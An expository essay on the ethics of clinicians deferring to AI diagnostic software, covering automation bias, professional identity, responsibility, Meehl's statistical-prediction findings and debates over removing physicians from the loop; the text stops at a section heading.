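# Professional identity of clinicians and the ethics of deferring judgement to machines

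## What it means for a clinician to defer to a machine

Clinicians (doctors, nurses, psychologists and others who treat patients) train for years to form their own judgements and take responsibility for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now reads scans, proposes diagnoses and recommends treatments, and it does some of these tasks as well as or better than the clinicians who use it. A clinician defers to the software when she lets its judgement stand in place of her own. The ethical questions are when she should do this and how it affects her responsibility to the patient.

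Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues wrote a hypothetical case for an experiment with mock jurors, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Most strokes come from a clot, which a drug called t-PA can dissolve, but it can also make a bleed in the brain far worse, so the patient has a CT scan first. Software flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist, the doctor who interprets it, sees no bleed and reports none. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

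Unlike in the hypothetical case, a radiologist at work does not know in advance whether the software is right. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reproduces real scans on which a radiologist missed a bleed and the software found it, though in one case the software named the wrong type of bleed. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* describes two patients whose scans the software wrongly flagged after surgery. Calcium deposits, blood vessels and thickened membranes can all cause false alarms, according to *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*.

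### Three acts with one name

Deferring means adopting a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. Overriding, which is what the radiologist did, means acting against the output after seeing it. Deferring also differs from being persuaded. If the radiologist checks the images again because of the flag and now notices a thin rim of blood, she has been persuaded by what she saw. She defers if she looks again, still sees nothing, and reports a possible bleed because the software flagged one.

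When a clinician defers to a machine in a single case, she has that patient's facts available. She may know, for instance, that the patient had brain surgery last week, which is a reason to doubt the machine's flag.

A radiology department could also hand over a whole class of tasks. It might rule that the software's answer about bleeding is final on every emergency head scan, and that radiologists handle the rest of the report. The case for such a rule rests on how software and radiologists perform over thousands of scans, and a radiologist working under it may have to let stand a result she would have disputed.

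Clinicians could also leave the review loop altogether. The software's result would go straight to the stroke team, who would act on it without any radiologist opening the images. A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. A department can let the software judge whether there is bleeding and still keep a radiologist in the loop, because she signs the report and can stop an absurd result. She can no longer do so once she is out of the loop, and usually a hospital or regulator, rather than the radiologist, will have made that choice.

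People who argue about deferring often treat a reason for one of these acts as a reason for another. If software outperforms radiologists on average, that is a reason to hand over the task, but it doesn't settle whether a radiologist who knows about a patient's surgery last week should defer on that patient's scan. A radiologist who does defer on that scan has not agreed that later scans need no human review.

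"Autonomous" can describe a system that produces a diagnosis on its own or one that also makes the final decision, a distinction Giubilini (2025) draws in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*. Assistive AI advises a clinician, who makes the decision even if she had little or no part in producing the advice. The output of autonomous AI takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. The same scan-reading program can be either, depending on how the hospital sets up the work. The distinction can also blur in practice, since a radiologist who approves every flag in two seconds is formally making the decisions but is actually deferring to the program.

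Some outputs are easier to defer to than others. Whether there is blood on the scan is a question of fact, on which the software might be what philosophers call an epistemic authority, a source so much better placed than the clinician that its view deserves special weight. Whether to give t-PA also depends on what risks the patient would accept. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, therefore object to treating every disagreement between doctor and machine as a contest over who knows better.

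### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A radiologist shows it if she reports a bleed because the software flagged one, when on her own she would have recognised a calcium deposit at a glance. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one knows it to be more accurate. The outcome of a single case does not establish either, since a radiologist who dismisses a flag and misses a bleed may have weighed the flag fairly and been wrong.

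It is hard for clinicians to weigh a machine's output fairly when the system is opaque, meaning that they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. A radiologist can question a colleague about a reading, but an outline drawn on an image gives her much less information to judge. Kao (2025) points out in *What Makes a Good Physician?* that even developers often cannot fully explain how their tools reach a result.

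Clinicians can also defer for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Grayson Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a lawyer can use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. A radiologist may therefore go along with an AI's flag to protect herself, even if she doesn't believe it, and the patient goes through extra scans and worry as a result.

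Habitually deferring to a machine may change the clinician. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse. Kao distinguishes it from "mis-skilling", in which a physician comes to default to AI, including its errors and biases, and from "never-skilling", in which a trainee never acquires the ability. All three could affect whether a clinician can still check the machine's output.

### Professionalism and professional identity

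Clinicians hold unusual powers over other people's bodies, and outsiders can seldom judge their work. Professionalism is the set of standards they accept in return for that authority: competence, service to patients, and self-regulation. In 2005 the Royal College of Physicians of London defined professionalism as the values, behaviours and relationships that support the public's trust in doctors. Virginia Tech Carilion (2025), an American medical school, has used this definition in teaching.

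Professional identity is a clinician's personal sense of who she is and what her work is. Unlike standards, which a regulator can write down and enforce, it has to develop over time. Richard Cruess and colleagues, adapting the sociologist Robert Merton, described it as a view of oneself that forms in stages as a trainee absorbs the profession's values, until she is "thinking, acting, and feeling like a physician". *Identity Work*, a study of doctors in training, quotes that definition and then criticises it.

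Students become clinicians through a process called socialisation. They copy role models and learn what their seniors respect. Some experiences affect them strongly, and the American Medical Association's *How to teach medical students to “feel” like physicians* gives two examples, the first contact with a cadaver and the death of a patient. Many medical schools add an oath to put the patient first. Trainees also gain responsibility in stages. A student examines patients, but a doctor checks the findings. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, may read the night's scans and have a senior radiologist review them in the morning. Doctors can sign alone once they are licensed and have finished training. A trainee is essentially someone whose work must be reviewed before it takes effect, and she becomes a full member of the profession by leaving that arrangement, so it is not surprising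 if she later dislikes deferring to a machine.

Researchers disagree about how deep this goes. *Identity Work* calls the Cruess definition deterministic, as if medical schools simply gave their students a fixed set of values. *Being, becoming, and belonging* (Sternszus, Steinert and colleagues, 2024), which Cruess co-wrote, revises the earlier account along similar lines. It argues that trainees examine the norms they meet, and that some resist them or merely act the part to get by. *Professional socialization as a complex adaptive process* (Goh, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 theories from medicine, nursing, pharmacy and allied health, and also describes a process that varies from person to person. The norms change too. Sternszus and colleagues mention parental leave and limits on working hours as changes that trainees drove. The expectation that doctors decide for themselves is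 also a norm that can change, though it is probably a more central one.

Professional identity in medicine is based on society's expectations of physicians' expertise, decision authority and responsibility, according to *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*. A machine that reads scans better than a radiologist affects all three. Identity threat is the expectation that something will damage one's standing as an expert or role as an independent decision-maker.

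Most of the literature is about doctors, but questions of professional identity and deference also arise in other professions. *Understanding and barriers of professional identity formation* gives a definition for nursing that is similar to the medical one: a sense of self shaped by the characteristics, norms and values of nursing. *Analysis of the concept of nurses’ autonomy in intensive care units* links autonomy to accountability, and one nurse interviewed for it said that physicians and nurses are each accountable for their own tasks. Psychologists practise under supervision before they qualify, and they face the question of whether to defer when, for example, software scores a patient's risk of suicide. Physician assistants diagnose and prescribe, usually in a formal arrangement with a physician. They and many nurses routinely follow another professional's decisions, so following a machine's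 advice may be less of a change for them. It may also put them in a difficult position if they have to act on an output that no physician has looked at.

### Four kinds of responsibility

After the patient's injury, somebody will want to know who was responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these meanings using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Four of them matter most when a clinician defers to a machine.

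Causal responsibility is the widest kind, because a party need only have been one cause of the harm, not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the act was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Both the radiologist's report and the treating physician's decision to give t-PA meet this test.

A person is answerable for a decision if others can ask her for the reasons behind it and she must give them. Giubilini takes his account of answerability from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to prevent it, even if she did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it does not, because people have no general obligation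 to guard against hidden vases. A doctor has an obligation to protect her patient from harm, so, like the lorry driver, she is answerable for harm she causes even when she is not at fault.

Many philosophers accept two conditions for moral blame, which Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) give in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The person must have had control over the action, and she must have understood well enough what she was doing and what would probably follow. She is excused if she lacked either control or understanding, unless that was due to her own recklessness or negligence. Porter and colleagues add that she must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect.

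Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm. In negligence, the branch of law that matters most here, the injured patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. A party can be liable without being to blame. For example, an employer often pays for an employee's negligence, although *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* notes that the lawsuit can still hurt the clinician professionally and personally.

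Writers do not observe these distinctions. "Accountability" in particular can mean answerability, blame or both, and *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* found authors using it interchangeably with "responsibility" and "liability".

Three versions of the scan show how the four can come apart.

| | Radiologist overrides a correct flag | Radiologist defers to a wrong all-clear | Software wrongly clears the scan; no radiologist looks |
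|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the harm | Radiologist, treating physician | Software, radiologist, treating physician | Software, treating physician, the hospital that set up the system |
| Who must answer | Radiologist for the report, physician for the drug | The same people, and the hospital for its choice of software | Hospital and manufacturer, physician for the drug |
| Who may deserve blame | Radiologist, if she dismissed the flag carelessly | Perhaps nobody; the manufacturer, if it hid a known weakness | Whoever knew the system was unsafe and used it anyway |
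| Whom the patient may sue | Radiologist or her employer | Most readily the radiologist or her employer | Hospital or manufacturer |

The software appears only in the top row. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot owe duties or deserve blame, since it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. *Beyond the algorithm*, on AI in radiology and oncology, warns against calling such tools "assistants" or "allies" because the words suggest a moral standing that the tools lack.

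The middle column is the awkward one for a clinician thinking of deferring. Giubilini suggests that the radiologist could answer that she acted in the patient's interest by using a tool that was better at diagnosis than she was. If that satisfies those entitled to ask, she has been answerable without being to blame. She may still be the easiest person to sue. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the legal consequences of a fault that lay with the system. Overriding the system doesn't protect a clinician either. Mock jurors judged the radiologist in the left-hand column more harshly when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag.

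### Where duty and habit part

A clinician ordinarily serves her patient by using her own trained judgement, so professionalism and professional identity call for the same conduct. But if radiologists who reviewed software's results overturned more correct answers than wrong ones, duty to the patient would require them to step back, even though their training inclines them to look and decide. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argued that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes, while a new AMA framework insisted that physicians remain central. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes the view of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but hold that a clinician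 must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. Part of this disagreement is the factual question of whether human review helps or harms, for which tasks and with which reviewers. The rest is about whether patients are owed a person who decides, and how many extra errors would be too many to accept in order to have one.

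## The argument that clinicians ought to defer

The idea that clinicians might serve patients better by deferring to a calculation is older than modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting how a person will turn out. A clinician can study the case and form an opinion, or someone can enter the same facts into a formula based on what happened to similar people. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

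### Why formulas tend to win

The earliest of these studies concerned parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner in Illinois, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added them up. One of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. His score was correct for 86% of the men it marked as likely to keep their parole and 51% of those it marked as likely to break it. The psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they thought likely to keep it, and 30% and 51% of those they thought likely to break it. They could also answer "uncertain", while his method classified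 everyone.

Later researchers pooled many such studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed predictions about health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Recht's count, clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and again found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The typical advantage is modest, and the two methods often perform about equally well, but clinicians seldom do clearly better. Even when accuracy is equal, a formula can be preferable because it leaves the clinician free for other work.

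Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set up the contest. The question has only a few possible answers, the clinician and the formula receive the same machine-readable data, and a judge scores both on their average over many cases. A simplified version of the reasoning starts with a group of patients whose data are identical, a share q of whom have the disease. Any consistent rule must give all these patients the same answer. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, answering "no disease" does an average harm of qM per patient, and answering "disease" does (1 − q)F. The better answer is therefore "disease" whenever q is greater than F/(F + M), which is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad. A statistician with enough past cases can estimate q and apply this rule. A clinician limited to the same data can at best match it.

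Real formulas fall short of this. Recht mentions missing data, badly chosen variables and populations that change faster than anyone updates the formula. Some medical risk scores stay the same for decades although they lose accuracy within years. Meehl also thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions and did not want to do away with them. Clinicians may also have to observe the patient and record the data the formula needs.

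A common objection is that statistics about groups don't apply to individual patients. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that a young offender does not have an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of offenders like him do. He will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued ten years later that if every patient were unique, clinicians would have no basis for choosing treatments either, because they too rely on what they have seen happen before. Hill seems right about this, but a clinician may still know something about a patient that the formula leaves out.

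In a famous example of Meehl's, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should override the formula. A clinician in the emergency department might be in the same position if the patient's notes record brain surgery last week and the software analyses only the images.

Meehl accepted that clinicians may be able to spot "broken legs", facts that make a case an exception to the formula, but he wanted their record checked. A researcher can collect all the cases in which a clinician said that this one was different and count how often she was right. If she still did worse than the formula, Meehl thought, it would be better to ignore her. His own comparisons gave clinicians and formulas the same information, so they support deferring when a clinician knows nothing extra, but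 they don't show how often she does know something extra or how well she uses it.

### The track-record argument

Meehl was comparing methods over many cases. Philosophers have developed a similar thought into an argument about what one person should believe in one case. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it the track-record argument and attributes it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and the epistemologist Linda Zagzebski. For a clinician and a piece of software it runs roughly as follows:

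1. On questions of a certain kind, the software reaches the right answer more often than the clinician does.
2. The clinician's aim is to reach the right answer as often as she can.
3. She has no good way of telling whether the case in front of her is one of the software's mistakes.
4. If she weighs her own reasons alongside the software's verdict, they will sometimes tip her towards a different answer, and she will then be wrong more often than right.
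5. She should therefore let the verdict replace her own reasons.

The conclusion is that a clinician may still have an opinion about the scan but should give it no weight in deciding what to report. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose the software gets 92% of cases right, the clinician gets 85% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The software will be right and the clinician wrong in 13.8% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 6.8%. When they disagree, the software is therefore about twice as likely as the clinician to be right, and a clinician who sides with herself without a special reason will lose accuracy on average.

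The argument depends heavily on its third step, which Lange's brief statement leaves implicit. A radiologist who knows about last week's surgery does have a way of telling that this flag is more doubtful than most, but strict pre-emption would require her to set that knowledge aside too.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. Some hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. Lange thinks that what matters is being reliably better placed to answer the question, and that some AI systems already are. He also sees why pre-emption might look even more attractive with machines than with people. A narrow AI system doesn't get tired, isn't subject to the social and economic pressures that can distort a human expert's opinion, and can improve much faster than a person gains expertise.

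### From accuracy to obligation

The track-record argument is about belief, but clinicians also have duties. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that when AI outperforms practitioners, they will acquire a "prima facie epistemic and professional obligation" to bring their verdicts into line with the system's. Such an obligation holds unless something weightier overrides it.

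The argument is an analogy. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion that an MRI expert would form, because the expert knows more about the field, makes more reliable diagnoses and predicts better. If a system beats the expert in all of these respects, the expert should adopt its verdict for the same reasons. A specialist who expects general practitioners to follow her readings but won't follow a better reader herself needs to identify a relevant difference between the two cases.

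If clinicians have an epistemic obligation to defer to a machine, a professional obligation seems to follow fairly easily. Clinicians have a professional duty to be competent and to serve their patients, and it is hard to see how a clinician serves a patient by acting on her own opinion when she has good reason to think the machine's is better.

Bjerring and Busch openly assume that the systems are better. They set aside that, at the time, researchers struggled to reproduce results, the field had no standard measures of performance, and developers did not have to publish their systems' failures. They also assume that the system will have more information than even expert clinicians, which is a large assumption, as one of their own examples shows. On scans of the retina, a system made referral errors in 5.5% of cases, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, but the gap between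 system and clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the strength of the obligation to defer might therefore depend on how much the clinician knows. A junior doctor with little information would have more reason to defer than an experienced one with a lot.

In a footnote, Bjerring and Busch mention two things that might override the obligation. Medical judgement may include practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, and patients may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis. The paper's main argument is that opaque systems conflict with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient decide together using shared information. Bjerring and Busch therefore set out the obligation partly to show how meeting it could undermine such care.

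Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens were more cautious in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020). They accepted that machine learning might make diagnosis more accurate, but thought that its opacity makes it hard for a clinician to assess how reliable a particular diagnosis is, and that using it therefore involves a trade-off.

### Lange's case against pre-emption

Lange himself rejects pre-emption. He argues that three objections philosophers have raised against deferring completely to human authorities are each stronger against deferring to machines.

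He begins with uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, and the person deferring may have a relevant fact that the authority lacks. If an opaque system is nearly always right, she may assume that it has already taken her fact into account. Like the track-record argument, this objection concerns accuracy. It combines Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula omits, with a prediction that clinicians will stop looking for such facts.

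Another worry is entrenchment. Someone who completely trusts a bad authority has no independent way to find out that it is bad. People can catch a human expert in a contradiction or a lapse of method, but AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, and some also shape what their users see. Lange is concerned with whole information environments, but something similar could happen on a smaller scale in a hospital. If radiologists stopped reading the scans that the software had cleared, they might not discover for a long time that it was missing a certain type of bleed.

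Pre-emption also leaves people without their own grounds for their beliefs. A doctor who adopts a colleague's view can usually reconstruct some of his reasoning. If she adopts a system's output without an explanation, she gives up her own reasons and gets no others. A defender of pre-emption could answer that the diagnosis is more likely to be correct, and that the patient came for a correct diagnosis. Anyone making the objection therefore has to give a further reason why the clinician's understanding matters, such as her need to notice when the system fails.

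In place of pre-emption Lange proposes a total-evidence view. The system's output is a strong reason, which the clinician adds to the reasons she already has. In practice she defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain. An example would be a child's scan, if the developers tested the software only on adults.
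- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of false alarms after surgery.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or machine, disagrees.
- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A clinician's disagreement alone is not on the list, because she counts as a conflicting authority only if her track record is comparable to the system's. A radiologist who looks again, sees nothing and has no other information should therefore report the possible bleed. The last condition, the broken leg, is easiest to apply when the clinician knows what information the system received. If the software received only the images, she can be sure that it did not use the notes, but she can be much less sure what a language model did not use if it has processed the patient's whole record.

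Lange thought in 2025 that few systems would easily meet his standard for an authority. He allowed that narrow imaging software could come close if it had passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians had a way to question odd results.

### What overriding costs

On Lange's view, clinicians defer unless one of the conditions holds, so they often do what pre-emption would require. Whether his view keeps the gain in accuracy depends on how well they use these exceptions.

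Suppose a system classifies 1,000 patients as having a disease or not, and gets 920 right. A clinician reviews every case and overrides 100. The system was wrong in 30 of those and right in 70, so she corrects 30 errors and introduces 70. The number of correct answers falls from 920 to 880, even though she had some skill at finding doubtful cases. The system's error rate was 30% in the cases she overrode, compared with 8% overall. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overriding helps only when the system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

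A more selective clinician could pass that test. Suppose she overrides the system only when she has a fact it lacks, which happens 20 times, and the system is wrong in 15 of those cases. The total rises to 930, more than pre-emption would achieve. Lange's view can therefore do better or worse than complete deference, and a clinician can't tell which from how confident she feels. A hospital could find out by applying Meehl's test, recording each override with its reason and later checking who was right. It might learn, for example, that "recent surgery" is a good reason to override the system but "looks normal to me" is a bad one.

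Mistakes rarely do equal harm, however. Suppose that all of the original 100 overrides change "no disease" to "disease", and that a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. The clinician prevents 270 units of harm by avoiding 30 misses and causes 70 units through 70 false alarms. Her patients are better off, even though accuracy still falls to 88%. If F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss, this kind of override is worthwhile whenever the system is wrong in more than F/(F + M) of the overridden cases. Here that threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

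Someone has to judge how bad each mistake is, so the figure of nine cannot come from a record of accuracy alone. That judgement is difficult in the stroke case, because a missed bleed can lead to a catastrophic injection, while a false alarm can keep a drug from a patient who needs it. The hospital could build its own judgement into the system by setting it to report disease whenever the estimated probability is above 10%. Many of the 100 overrides might then be unnecessary, and the clinician would again need a fact that the system lacked to justify an override. But the hospital would have made the value judgement for every patient, including those who would have weighed the risks differently.

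### The argument for leaving the loop

In Lange's account, as in Bjerring and Busch's, a clinician still receives the machine's output and forms a judgement. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla went further in a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Their central claim is that if AI alone is consistently better at a task than physicians alone, it is also better than physicians and AI working together. They add that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. Owens reports their forecast that autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

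Reaching a conclusion about what anyone ought to do also requires a moral premise, roughly that patients should have the most accurate care available. Given that premise, a hospital that keeps a reviewing physician who lowers accuracy is harming patients for the sake of reassurance. The obligation that Bjerring and Busch placed on the practitioner would then fall mainly on whoever designs the work.

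*Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports Emanuel's explanation of how a doctor's review can make care worse. If AI is right 99.9% of the time, he argues, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. Such a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases. A clinician who corrects that mistake but wrongly overrides one other case has done no net good if the two errors are equally harmful. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she can raise at most eight false alarms for the one miss she catches and still do more good than harm.

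The argument also requires that physicians keep overriding the system as it improves, since a clinician who hardly ever did so would do little damage. The essay cites algorithm aversion, which about 75% of studies on the subject have found and which is strongest among highly trained experts. It also predicts that deskilling will make physicians' corrections worse. Its evidence for the conditional claim itself comes largely from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI.

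They also draw an analogy with chess. As Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises it, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of human and computer. Chess fits Meehl's conditions almost perfectly, because player and program see the same board and nobody disputes who won. In medicine, a patient may forget to mention a symptom, or the record may contain an old mistake. The analogy therefore supports the essay where the information is complete, but much less so where part of the work is finding out what is true of the patient.

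The authors make one exception, for radiology. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, they think radiology works best with people and AI together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. Their conditional argument therefore gives no reason, so far, to remove the radiologist from the decision about the head scan.

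They list other caveats too. Medical Economics notes that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies still found physicians equal or better, for instance on cases with atypical features. It also notes that language models can behave unpredictably when researchers try to make them fail. Emanuel told Southwick that AI will inevitably make mistakes, and that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that without evidence from real-world medicine the claim "remains unproven". Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, says that doing better on measurable steps, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, does not always leave patients healthier. This is a serious gap in the argument, because its moral premise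 is about patients' care but most of its evidence is about scores on tasks.

Two of the authors stand to gain if readers accept the argument. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics* raises the possibility that this is "the strongest possible conflict of interest". The oncologist Vinay Prasad answers that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. The authors' financial interest is a reason to look closely at how they chose their evidence, though it doesn't refute their argument. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. As epocrates points out, newer models have since replaced several of those in the studies the authors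 rely on. The newer models are likely to be better, which supports the authors' forecast but doesn't show how physicians and those models perform together.

The essay's main target is Robert Wachter, a physician who argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians aided by AI, and that care by AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Both sides can imagine a two-tier health system, but they disagree about which tier would be worse. A hospital that removes physicians to save money gives its poorer patients inferior care if Wachter is right. But if Emanuel and his co-authors are right, patients who pay extra for a physician may be paying for more mistakes.

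In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), the two sides agree on a good deal. Wachter grants that AI will often do better than doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way". He even expects AI to learn to put together an accurate picture of a messy real case. But he objects that physicians do much besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will go on valuing this other work. He compares physicians to doormen, who do more than open the door, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths.

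Their reply works only if keeping the physician means keeping her power to overrule the diagnosis, but a hospital could keep her without that power. It could let the software's diagnosis stand while a physician explains it, asks what the patient wants and stays with the case. The person doing this might not need to be a physician. Prasad imagines the essay's authors proposing AI with a local oncology nurse, chosen for bedside manner, who visits patients at home.

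## The arguments for keeping the judgement with a clinician

If a hospital lets software make the diagnosis and keeps a physician only to talk with the patient, people who object need to say what the patient loses. Ethicists have given three main answers: treatment depends on what the patient values, patients are entitled to reasons, and someone must be accountable for the outcome. All three arguments are stronger for choosing a treatment than for interpreting a scan.

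### What the patient cares about

Two people with the same cancer can reasonably want different treatments. One may accept months of nausea for a better chance of long survival, while the other would rather feel well for a shorter time. Software that recommends a treatment has to rank these outcomes, and the people using it may not see how it does so.

Critics often cite Watson for Oncology, developed by IBM with cancer specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, Watson took details such as age, stage of cancer and test results from the patient's record and drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, which is how long patients live without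 the cancer returning. Doctors could look up the side effects of each treatment, but these did not affect the ranking.

Ranking treatments by survival alone leaves out how much a month on each treatment is worth to the patient. Suppose treatment A gives a patient 30 more months on average and treatment B gives her 24, but A makes her so ill that a month on it is worth only a fraction q of a month on B. A is better for her if 30q is greater than 24, or q is above 0.8. A patient who puts q at 0.9 should choose A, and one who puts it at 0.6 should choose B. Ranking by survival alone sets q at 1 for everybody, and more accurate survival estimates would not correct this.

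*Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes the danger as machine paternalism. Paternalism means acting in someone's supposed best interests against her expressed wishes, and medicine has been moving away from it. The worry is that the programmers' values will take the place the doctor's values used to have, and that a ranked list on a screen will look like a scientific finding.

Critics of Watson argue that the patient's own priorities should determine how her options are ranked. A doctor can ask her what she wants once the list is on the screen, but the critics reply that she is then reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's priorities. They call for "value-flexible" systems, which take in the patient's goals before ranking anything.

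Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that reasoning about what to do requires premises about what is good for the person concerned, which a prediction doesn't supply. In his example, a patient, Hannah, might reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something she lives for, or because her religion forbids it. However accurate the system is, its output cannot by itself determine what Hannah's treatment should be.

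These are reasons against letting the machine's ranking decide, but it doesn't follow that the clinician should decide instead. In the example above, q belongs to the patient. A program can ask her for it as well as a doctor can, and a value-flexible system would do so. Couët and colleagues found that few clinicians consistently try to involve patients in decisions, and that even fewer adjust care to patients' preferences. A doctor who favours aggressive treatment may also be applying a hidden ranking of her own.

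Bjerring and Busch think clinicians have a prima facie obligation to align with a superior system, but that patients' values pose little difficulty as long as the system only advises. If its recommendation clashes with what the patient cares about, she and her doctor can look for another treatment, and her values may override the obligation. Di Nucci and colleagues also distinguish delegating advice from delegating the decision. They think delegating the decision would require what they call a strategic reason, meaning that the system does the job better than the best human experts. An economic reason, such as saving doctors' time, would not be enough, because the priority in choosing a cancer treatment is that the patient gets the best recommendation.

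IBM promoted Watson partly on how often it agreed with specialists. In a study in Thailand, Watson and the specialists agreed in 83% of cases, though researchers counted it as agreement if the specialists' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber lists. Agreement with doctors cannot show that a system is better than they are, so it gives no strategic reason to defer to the system. Nor does it show whether either chose what the patient would have wanted. Some disagreements arose because the Thai oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer, so the dispute was partly about whose standards to apply.

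A more useful measure is value congruence, which is whether the treatment a patient ends up with matches the priorities she stated. Researchers could borrow it from work on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. A hospital could compare doctors and a machine on this measure, and the argument from values would support giving the judgement to whichever did better.

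Finding out what a patient wants can take more than a form. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, who would put up with severe discomfort from chemotherapy to live longer. Her clinician, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. But Alice wants the extra time to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy would not keep her alive that long, she may have no reason to endure it, and even a system trained to maximise length of life might recommend palliative care, which aims at comfort. Checking that the system's goal matches Alice's stated preference is therefore not enough for Bob to decide whether to defer to it. Someone has to ask her why she wants more time. A clinician may do this well, but many don't, and software could learn to do it.

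### What the clinician can explain

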